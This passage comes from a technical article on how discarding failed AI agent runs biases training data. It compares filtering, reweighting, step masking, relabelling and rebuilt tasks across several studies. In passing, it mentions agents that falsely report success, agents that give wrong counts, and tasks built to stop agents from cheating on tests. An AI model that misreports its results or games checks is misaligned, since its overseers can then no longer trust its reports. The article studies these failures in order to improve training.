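| All 16,000 runs | 58.8% | 41.3% | 31.9% |
| Random 4,000 | 58.2% | 44.3% | 32.0% |
| Highest-scoring 4,000 | 60.6% | 47.7% | 35.3% |

Training on the whole pool did not improve the model on any of the three. Training on the selected runs beat training on random ones by 2.4, 3.4 and 3.3 points, so the number of runs can't explain the advantage. However, this filter keeps a fixed quarter of the pool, so it may have discarded many correct patches. The experiment supports selecting good runs, but it is less direct evidence about removing failures.

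In the web experiment, adding 677 rejected runs to the 2,322 accepted ones lowered the score by 4.5 points, or about 17 of the 381 tasks. The rejected runs made the training set 29% larger, but the extra data did not make up for the lower quality.

*ML-AutoResearch* (2026), which trains agents to do machine-learning research, also supports filtering. It compared training on all runs, on runs above a score threshold, and on runs that beat a baseline solution. The runs that beat the baseline worked best.

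### How much could be chance?

On a benchmark of 89 tasks, one task is worth 1.1 points, so the 2.3-point gap in *Terminal-World* is two tasks. Pi and colleagues report an uncertainty of about 2.2 points for scores in the same range on the same benchmark. If the *Terminal-World* scores are equally uncertain, the uncertainty of the difference between two of them is

√(2.2² + 2.2²) ≈ 3.1 points

which is larger than the gap. To reduce it to 1.1 points, half the size of the gap, the developers would have to evaluate each model about eight times. The gap is the same for both model sizes, which makes chance a little less likely. But if both models trained on the same two datasets, an unlucky choice of runs would have affected both.

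Repeating the training can also change the score. In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) ran more than 100 controlled experiments on training data, most of which trained Qwen3-8B on 10,000 runs. Two of these experiments appear to follow the same recipe, with all tasks from SWE-smith. The resulting models scored 6.4% and 4.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, and 17.6% and 14.8% on a separate set of 100 similar tasks. The scores from two versions of what seems to be the same dataset therefore differed by about as much as those from the filtered and unfiltered sets in *Terminal-World*.

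The evidence for filtering has the same weakness. Wu and colleagues averaged six evaluations of each model, with spreads of 2.1 and 2.7 points for the two versions trained on harder tasks. If those are standard deviations, the 2.2-point gain has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the gain is suggestive but not conclusive. That error doesn't include the variation from repeating the training. The 0.4-point gain on simpler tasks is indistinguishable from zero.

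Zeng and colleagues' 2.4-point gain on SWE-bench Verified amounts to 12 of 500 tasks. The uncertainty would be about 3 points if the results were independent, but it is probably smaller because both models attempted the same tasks. The gain is more convincing because scores also rose on the other two benchmarks.

Pi and colleagues' gap of 7.3 points, with an uncertainty of about 3.1, is the hardest to attribute to chance. But their unfiltered set was also more than three times as large as the filtered one.

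### Does the amount of data explain the results?

The amount of data probably explains much of the gap in Pi and colleagues' results. They trained for two passes over each dataset, so training on all the runs took about 4,100 updates, while training on only the successes took 1,300. In a separate experiment, scores kept rising as they trained on larger fractions of their synthetic data.

They also tested removing incomplete runs from a second collection, made from existing mathematics, coding and software problems. This removed only 13% of the runs, compared with 60% of the synthetic ones, and the score fell from 9.7% to 8.1%, well within the uncertainty. On the mathematics problems alone, the score rose from 5.4% to 7.2%, which could also be chance. One would expect such small effects if the harm came mainly from the loss of data.

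But the number of runs cannot fully explain the drop. Some of the synthetic tasks were existing problems that a model had adapted, and the rest were new tasks that a model had built by combining basic command-line skills. Training on only the 139,841 runs from the skill-based tasks gave 12.4%, the same as training on the whole collection, while training on the 124,366 runs from the adapted problems gave only 6.2%. If success filtering removed a larger share of the skill-based runs than of the others, the change in the mix of tasks could account for part of the drop.

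Data from Wu and colleagues allow a rough correction for the size of the training set. An unfiltered set of 17,600 simpler tasks gave a score of 53.2%, and one of 35,100 gave 56.0%. Linear interpolation gives a score of about 54.5% for 25,400 unfiltered runs. The filtered set of that size scored 56.4%, so filtering may have raised the score by improving the average quality of the data about as much as it lowered the score by removing runs. The scores are too noisy for a firm conclusion.

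Zeng and colleagues found no clear benefit from adding more unfiltered data. On two benchmarks, the model did about as well when trained on 4,000 random runs as on all 16,000, and on the third it did better with fewer runs.

*ZGCM-1* (2026), which presents an open model with 7 billion parameters, plans another controlled comparison of successes and failures. It will use 22,309 command-line runs by Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2, of which 15,748 passed. The full set is again larger than the successes alone, here by 42%, so the experiment would also need a random sample of 15,748 runs from the full set to match the amount of data.

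### Does it depend on the model being trained?

In the first table, both Qwen3 models did better with failed runs in the training data, while the Qwen3.5 models did better without them or about equally well either way. The two generations started from very different levels. Before training, Qwen3-8B solved 2.5% of Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Qwen3.5-27B solved 41.6%.

A plausible explanation is that a weak model has to learn the basics, such as how to format a command, read its output and navigate a file system. It can learn these from a failed run about as well as from a successful one. A stronger model already has these skills, so it gains less from a failed run and may still learn to repeat the mistakes in it.

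Two results cast doubt on this explanation. Llama 2 was a very weak agent in 2023, but filtering helped it. Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, improved Qwen3.5-27B with a dataset that probably includes many failures. They collected two runs for each of 1,535 long tasks, about 3,070 runs, and kept 2,852. The model that produced the runs passed half of the tasks in a sample of 100. If that rate holds for the whole collection, about 1,535 runs failed and the filters removed at most 218 of them, so at least 46% of the kept runs are failures.

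Training on this set raised the score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 41.6% to 55.8%. Starting from the same model, Wu and colleagues reached 52.8% with about 32,000 runs selected by their verifier. Evidently, failed runs don't prevent a large improvement in a strong model. But the comparison can't show whether failed runs help, because the tasks, their length and the model that produced the runs also differ.

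The split by generation could also reflect which model produced the runs. DeepSeek-V3.2 produced them in both experiments with Qwen3 models. It solves 38% of Terminal-Bench 2.0, about 15 times as many tasks as an untrained Qwen3-8B. Even when it fails, most of its actions may be better than those the smaller model would have taken. The two experiments also share a benchmark and agent software, so they are not fully independent evidence.

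Which agent produces the runs can matter far more than whether the runs succeed. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 35,800 existing runs from public collections, and its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 fell from 46.2% to 40.3%. They then had Qwen3.7-Max attempt tasks recovered from those runs. Training on the new runs, without any success filtering, raised the score to 52.9%. The 12.6-point difference between the two trained models is several times larger than any effect of filtering in the same project. The public runs came from a mixture of agents, so their inconsistency may have lowered the score as well as their low quality.

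However, Raoof and colleagues found that the model with the highest benchmark score doesn't necessarily produce the best runs for training other models. A model's success rate is therefore not enough to judge whether its failed runs are worth keeping.

### What counts as a failure?

"Failure" also means different things across the experiments. In the work by Pi and colleagues, most of the runs that success filtering removed were incomplete. In *Terminal-World*, a failure is a run that doesn't pass tests written by a model. In the web experiment, it is a run that a judge model rejects, and in *ML-AutoResearch* it can be a working solution that is no better than the baseline.

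Many of the runs marked as failures in *Terminal-World* may have succeeded. The developers gave 300 failed runs to four judge models, which found by majority vote that the agent had completed the task in 67.7% of them. If the judges were right and the developers drew the reduced dataset at random, about 81% of its runs were successful, made up of the 40% that passed and about two-thirds of the other 60%. The experiment would then mostly show the value of keeping good runs that a faulty verifier had rejected.

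The judges may be too generous, though. They read the instructions and the run, which can end with a convincing but false claim of success. Zeng and colleagues tested how well models, including GLM-5, one of the four judges, could tell correct patches from incorrect ones. GLM-5's AUROC was 0.73 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.63 on a multilingual set, even though it could compare each patch with a correct solution. The four judges in *Terminal-World* agreed fairly well, but they could have made the same mistakes.

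Success may also be the wrong criterion for choosing runs. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) studies agents that fine-tune other language models, and compares selecting runs by how the agent behaved with selecting them by the result. The project's list of bad behaviours includes using too little training data and failing to deliver a final model.

Selecting runs by behaviour gave an overall score of 30.66, compared with 26.13 for selecting by result. The agent trained on runs with good results improved the model in eight of the 12 test settings, compared with seven for the agent trained on well-behaved runs. But the agent trained on good results never completed a successful training run in two settings, while the agent trained on well-behaved runs completed at least one in every setting. With only 12 settings, this is weak evidence, but it fits the earlier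 point that a good result can come from a bad process.

### Dropping a failed run can also drop its task

*Terminal-World*'s dataset has one run per task, so when the developers dropped a failed run, they also dropped the only example of that task. They were therefore comparing 2,300 tasks that DeepSeek-V3.2 could solve with a reduced set of 2,300 tasks, which were of ordinary difficulty if the set was chosen at random. Training on the reduced set may have worked better because it covered harder tasks, even if the model learned nothing useful from the failed runs themselves.

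The choice of tasks can change scores by much more than the gap in that experiment. Raoof and colleagues compared 95 sources of tasks, with 10,000 runs for each. Scores differed by about 30 points on a 100-task sample of SWE-bench Verified and by about 10 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Most of those sources differ from one another far more than the two *Terminal-World* datasets do, but even a modest change in the mix of tasks could produce a two-point gap.

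Wu and colleagues' experiment with one codebase also had one run per task, and filtering removed 28% of the runs, compared with 51% with two codebases. The larger benefit on harder tasks may simply reflect the larger share of failures, rather than greater harm from each failure. Harder tasks produce more bad examples to remove, but removing them also takes away more of the tasks that the agent most needs to practise. To separate these effects, a developer would need both passing and failing runs of the same tasks.

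## How can the bias be measured and reduced?

Developers can measure what their discard rules remove only if they keep a record of the removed runs. They don't need to train on those runs or even store them in full. One line per attempt is enough for most purposes, if it contains:

- the task, and the model and settings that attempted it
- the length in turns, tokens and minutes
- how the run ended (the agent submitted its work, the run hit a limit or crashed, or the user left)
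- the verifier's result, with "unknown" kept separate from "failed"
- every discard rule that the run broke

The last item matters because a run can break several rules. If the log contains only the first rule a run broke, the developers can't tell how many runs they would get back by relaxing one rule.

Totals are a poor substitute for a log with one line per attempt. For example, the totals in *Marathoner* allow a wide range for the share of tasks with no kept run, while such a log would give the exact share.

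Recording the reason for each discard is useful because some discards are easier to defend than others. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge model to drop runs in which a command-line agent repeats the same command, ignores error messages, gives up at the first obstacle or refuses the task. Dropping the repetitive runs is easy to defend because an agent shouldn't learn to copy them. But refusing is sometimes the right response to an impossible task, and a developer who logs refusals separately can read a few to check whether they were justified.

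Leaving out why attempts ended can also make a success rate impossible to interpret. In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, GPT-4o solved 4.6% of 2,438 tasks in one batch of attempts and 7.7% in another, when its choices were more random. According to the paper, infrastructure errors stopped some attempts in the first batch, so its true rate may be higher. Without a count of those attempts, readers can't tell whether the extra randomness explains all of the gap or very little of it.

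### Comparing kept and discarded runs

The next step is to compare the two groups, and averages alone can be misleading. In the same SWE-Gym data, the 491 successful runs averaged 39.9 messages and the 5,557 failed ones 39.2, which suggests that success filtering hardly changes the length of runs. The full distributions are very different:

| Messages per run | Successful runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
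| 5th percentile | 19 | 9 |
| 25th percentile | 25 | 9 |
| Median | 33 | 29 |
| 75th percentile | 47.5 | 61 |
| 90th percentile | 65 | 100 |

At least a quarter of the failed runs ended almost immediately, and at least a tenth came close to the maximum of 101 messages. Success filtering removes most of both groups, and their effects on the average run length cancel out.

Comparing the mix of tasks among the successes with the mix in the full set can be just as informative. Nearly a third of the SWE-Gym tasks come from pandas, a data analysis library, but only 70 of the 491 successes (14%) do. Discarding failures may not explain the whole gap, because about two in five successes came from a smaller subset of tasks whose mix may differ.

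The most useful comparison is between tasks of different difficulty. A developer can group tasks by success rate and calculate the probability that a run in each group is retained. This requires several attempts per task, because a single failure could come from a hard task or an unlucky attempt.

### How far off could the success rate be?

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 runs, of which 300 succeed and 500 fail. The developers drop the other 200 without learning their results. The success rate among the scored runs is 300/800, or 37.5%. The true rate could be anywhere from 30%, if all the dropped runs would have failed, to 50%, if they would all have succeeded.

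The gap between these bounds always equals the share of runs dropped, here 20 percentage points. Collecting another 10,000 runs under the same rule would not narrow it.

Developers can narrow the range by finding the results of a random sample of the dropped runs. They might let timed-out runs continue, rerun the tests on a saved environment, or have a person grade the work. If 10 of 50 sampled runs succeeded, the best estimate is that 40 of the 200 dropped runs did, and the overall rate is 34%, give or take about 2 points. The sample has to be random because the runs that are easiest to grade may not be typical.

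A check like this could show whether dropping server faults changes the results in *Explore More, Drift Less*, which did not measure the effect. The check would also help supply the retention probabilities needed for the log-odds correction to an agent's confidence.

### Reweighting the runs that remain

Once the developers know the retention probabilities, they can give each kept run a weight of

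weight = 1 / retention probability

Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting. Wald used the same idea to restore the lost planes.

In the earlier example, an agent attempted three tasks 1,000 times each and succeeded in 900, 500 and 50 runs. Their successful runs get weights of 1.11, 2 and 20 respectively, so each task counts as 1,000 runs and makes up a third of the training. This removes the bias towards easy tasks and takes almost no extra computing.

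Weighting the runs this way adds noise. The 50 successes on the hard task now have as much influence as the 900 on the easy one, so any quirk they share has a large effect on the model. The effective size of a weighted sample is commonly calculated as (Σw)²/Σw², where w is each run's weight. Here, the 1,450 kept runs are equivalent to only about 389 equally weighted ones. Capping the weights at 5 raises the effective size to about 1,160, but the hard task then makes up only 11% of the training.

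Reweighting also gives false passes more influence, because they are concentrated on the hard task. If the verifier accepts 2% of failed runs, reweighting raises false passes from about 2% to about 10% of the total training weight.

Reweighting can't restore a task that the agent never solved, because its retention probability is zero. On other tasks, it makes successful runs count for more but doesn't show the model how the failed runs went wrong, so it doesn't improve recovery or calibration.

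Developers should also weight kept runs by task, not by path. In the port example, success filtering reduced guessing from 80% of runs to 72%. If developers weighted each kept run by one over its path's chance of passing, the 480 successful guesses would count as 800 and the 190 look-ups as 200. This would return guessing to 80% and undo the improvement from filtering.

### More attempts at hard tasks

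Developers can collect more successes instead of counting the same few many times. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) developed this approach for mathematics problems in their paper *DART-Math*. They first examined MetaMathQA, a popular training set made by success filtering. About half of the hardest problems in its source had no new solution. The hardest level had the most problems but supplied only 10.5% of the solutions.

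One remedy that has been tried is to keep generating solutions until every problem has 40 correct ones. Another is to make the number of correct solutions proportional to how often the model fails, with up to 192 for the hardest problems and at least one for the easiest. Both stop after a fixed number of attempts so that an impossible problem can't use up the budget.

To isolate the effect of the mix, Tong and colleagues compared these sets with an ordinary filtered set of the same size, about 590,000 examples. With the new sets, two general models with 7 and 8 billion parameters scored 3.1 to 4.5 points higher on average across six benchmarks. Two stronger models gained only 0.6 to 1.1 points. Tong and colleagues suggest that the stronger models already had most of the skills they could learn from these problems. Current models are much stronger than any of the four, so their gains may be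 closer to the smaller figures.

Collecting the full quota of solutions for more than 95% of the problems took about 150 million attempts and 160 days of computing on a single A100, a data-centre chip. Reaching 90% would have taken somewhat over 15 million attempts, so most of the attempts went to the last few hard problems.

This approach is less practical for agents. A task with a 5% success rate needs 20 attempts per success on average, and each attempt may take an hour instead of a few seconds. In *From Patches to Trajectories*, one attempt at each of 1,800 coding tasks took about 68 GPU-hours. Four attempts at each took 272, but the extra attempts helped only with tasks that the agent solved at least once in four tries. A task with a 5% success rate has a 19% chance of that. Checking and revising individual steps produced a better agent with slightly less computing than the four attempts.

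Agent developers therefore try to direct more attempts to tasks where the agent succeeds less often. *EvoCUA*, which trains agents to operate a computer, sets increasing attempt budgets, each requiring a lower success rate than the last. It stops working on a task at the first budget where the agent meets the required rate. For example, it might stop after four attempts if at least three passed, and otherwise continue to eight.

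*SlimSearcher* (2026), a paper on web research agents, runs its agent four times on each question and keeps only the questions that the agent solved in some attempts but not all. This removes trivial and impossible questions, but also most hard questions that the agent could solve with more tries.

The table applies several of these rules to the three example tasks. The first three columns show each task's share of the training data, assuming a perfect verifier. The last column shows the share of false passes if the verifier accepts 2% of failed runs.

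| Rule | 90% task | 50% task | 5% task | False passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every success | 62% | 34% | 3% | 2% |
| Keep at most one success from eight attempts | 43% | 43% | 14% | 6% |
| Keep one success if some but not all of four attempts pass | 24% | 62% | 13% | 6% |
| Collect equal numbers of successes | 33% | 33% | 33% | 10% |
| Collect successes in proportion to the failure rate | 6% | 32% | 61% | 18% |

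The sampling rules that favour hard tasks most also let through the most false passes. Collecting a fixed number of successes per task is particularly risky when a task is impossible, because every pass is then false. If the verifier wrongly passes 2% of failed attempts, about 2,000 attempts at an impossible task would produce 40 false passes.

### Are caps a cheaper alternative?

Capping the number of successes kept per task requires no extra attempts, since it only discards surplus successes on easy tasks. However, the evidence that a cap improves the agent is weak. In the SWE-Gym experiment, the agent scored 9.7% with a cap of two, which kept 62 runs, and 9.3% with no cap, which kept all 172. The benchmark has 300 tasks, so the two scores differ by one task. With a cap of three, the agent scored only 7.7%. There is no obvious reason for that cap to do worse than both, so chance probably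 explains much of the variation. It is safer to conclude that the developers could drop almost two-thirds of the successes without harming the agent.

A very low cap may also leave too few examples of hard tasks. Tong and colleagues found that guaranteeing one correct solution for every hard problem did not significantly improve scores on a difficult test set, but collecting many did.

Choosing which success to keep can worsen the bias towards lucky paths. *SlimSearcher* keeps the successful run with the lowest combined use of tool calls and tokens, and the SWE-Gym cap gives priority to runs with fewer turns. In the port example, guessing takes fewer steps than looking the number up, so if a task had one success of each kind, selecting this way would always keep the guess.

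### Larger groups in reinforcement learning

Group-based reinforcement learning needs groups that contain both passes and failures. If each of n attempts passes with probability p, the chance of such a group is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a task with a 5% success rate, this is 34% with 8 attempts and 81% with 32. *Explore More, Drift Less* turns the formula into a rule for choosing the group size. To reach a target chance τ on the hardest tasks, the group needs roughly

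n ≥ log(1 − τ) / log(1 − p)

A target of 80% requires 32 attempts if p is 5%, and about 160 if it is 1%.

Smaller groups gave a much lower score in the developers' tests, although they also cut the total number of runs by three-quarters. Removing the hardest tasks from training lowered the score by 6.0 points. Those tasks kept producing mixed groups long after the agent had mastered the easy ones, which supports keeping them. Each result comes from a single training run, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain.

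Larger groups also give a lone success more influence. If only one of n attempts passes, its score is √(n − 1), or +5.6 in a group of 32, while each failure scores −0.18. The added influence is useful if the agent has found a real solution, but harmful if the pass is false.

### Training on the good steps of failed runs

None of these methods uses the failed runs as examples. Step Rejection Fine-Tuning, by Slinko and colleagues, does so by masking only the mistakes. A critic, here the model Claude 4 Sonnet, labels every step of a failed run as good, unnecessary or harmful. The training loss becomes

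L = −Σ wₜ log p(step t | everything before it)

where wₜ is 0 for a harmful step and 1 for any other. The harmful steps stay in the context, so the model can learn how the agent responded to a mistake without learning to make it.

The argument for this method is that most of a failed run may be sound. Slinko and colleagues labelled 20 runs by hand and concluded that at most 24% of the steps in failed runs were mistakes. Training on failed runs alone, without any masking, raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 7.0% to 28.5%.

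The main comparison used 5,000 successful runs and 5,000 failed ones:

| Training data | Solved | Solved at least once in seven tries |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs only | 30.9% | 45.8% |
| All runs, nothing masked | 28.5% | 43.8% |
| All runs, harmful steps masked in failed runs | 32.2% | 45.8% |
| All runs, harmful steps masked in every run | 29.4% | 41.2% |

Masking improved the score by 1.3 points over ordinary success filtering and by 3.7 points over training on everything, which is Slinko and colleagues' headline figure. Repeating the training with a different random seed changes the score by about 1.1 points on average, so the real advantage over filtering could be smaller than 1.3 points. In a separate test on failed runs alone, with two or three training runs for each version, masking added 1.1 points.

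Adding failed runs did not increase the number of tasks the model could solve at least once (last column), even though failed runs should cover more of the hard tasks. Instead, the model became more consistent on tasks it could already solve some of the time.

The critic cost $660 for 5,000 runs, or about 13 cents each. In the runs labelled by hand, it caught only 28% of the harmful steps, and about 40% of the steps it flagged were not harmful. The model therefore still trained on most of the mistakes. A better critic might produce a larger gain, but masking flagged steps in successful runs as well made the agent worse. If a failed run ends with the agent falsely reporting success and the critic does not flag that step, the model learns to make the same claim.

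*EvoCUA* includes impossible tasks in its training set, and a run on one of these can count as a success if the agent declares that the task can't be done. A judge masks redundant steps in ordinary successes, but for impossible tasks the developers remove all the intermediate actions and keep only the reasoning and the final declaration. This gives the agent examples of stopping, but it may also teach it to give up without investigating, because the examples leave out the actions that revealed the problem.

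### Relabelling a failure as a success at something else

An agent that fails at one task may still have done another one correctly. *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) adapts a 2017 technique called hindsight experience replay to reuse such runs. A model first discards runs with serious flaws, such as invented observations. For each remaining run, it lists what the agent accomplished and writes a new request that the run would satisfy. A second, independent model must agree that the run fulfils the new request.

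Ding took 500 successful and 3,000 failed runs by GPT-3.5 on WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, and produced 2,144 relabelled runs from the failures. Adding relabelled runs to the training data raised scores by 7.6 to 11.4 points over training on successes alone, across four models and two benchmarks. The training data did not include the test tasks.

Further tests with a 7-billion-parameter model help to explain its gain on WebArena:

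| Training data | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Failed runs with their original requests | 13.9% |
| Successful runs only | 17.8% |
| Failed runs matched with random requests | 20.4% |
| Relabelled runs, supervised fine-tuning only | 24.0% |
| Relabelled runs, full method | 26.5% |

The full method also trains the model to prefer each run under its new request to the same run under the old one, which accounts for 2.5 points of the 8.7-point gain. Choosing the right request clearly helped, but some of the remaining gain may come from having more data, since even random requests gave a better result than the successes alone.

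Relabelling restores some of the missing variety. The new requests covered 14 of 18 groups of similar tasks, compared with 11 for the successful runs. Relabelling works best on unfinished runs and runs that missed one of the user's conditions. It adds little for tool errors, which leave almost nothing to relabel. Processing all 3,000 runs cost $2.98 and took 26 minutes.

In a check by human annotators, using a second model and removing badly flawed runs reduced the share of invalid labels from 5.9% (10 of 169) to 2.9% (4 of 137). With counts this small, the improvement could be due to chance. The filter is also wasteful, since the annotators judged 39% of the rejected labels to be valid.

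One published example shows how an error can get through. A user asked which open issues in a software project had gone 30 days without an update. The agent found 11 open issues, 8 of them recently updated, but reported 8 open issues, none of them stale. By those numbers, three were stale, so its answer was wrong. The new request asked for all open issues and their dates. Both models accepted it because the agent had retrieved all 11, even though its answer mentioned only 8.

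Relabelled requests can also be valid but unlike those users would make. In another example, the user wanted a Michelin-starred Italian restaurant in Hangzhou with vegan menus that was open late on Sundays, and the new request dropped the star and the opening time. Someone might ask for that, but if relabelling keeps removing the difficult condition, the training data will again favour easy tasks. Relabelling also loses chances to teach the agent to report that nothing matches. And because the new request always fits what the agent did, it can make an aimless run look purposeful.

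### Rebuilding failures as new tasks

Developers can also discard the failed run but keep the task and the conditions that caused the failure. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes two pipelines that do this. In the first, employees use the latest model in their daily work and report cases where it fails. DeepSeek builds imitations of the tools involved, with the same inputs, outputs and restrictions, and recreates the surrounding conversation. The agent can then face the same situation many times in reinforcement learning.

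The second pipeline starts with coding sessions from employees and outside partners and keeps those that were very complex or went badly, which is nearly the reverse of success filtering. One agent chooses a starting point and decides what the tests should check, and another builds the environment and removes any traces of the solution. Several agents then attempt the task, and an inspector looks for faulty tests, mismatched instructions and ways to cheat. If it finds a problem, a repair agent fixes the task and sends it back for another check.

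Unlike reweighting, this can add tasks to the training set that the agent has never solved. It also lets the agent practise in the situations where it fails. DeepSeek attributes essentially all of its gains in this stage of training to better data and environments, but rebuilt failures were only part of that work, so their contribution is unknown.

The method needs far more work per task than masking or relabelling, and a rebuilt environment may lack whatever caused the original failure. The repair agent also adjusts tests that are too difficult, which could remove the hardest part of a task. The first pipeline depends on people reporting failures, so it misses sessions that users close without complaint. DeepSeek's employees probably also notice and report different problems from those that make ordinary users give up.
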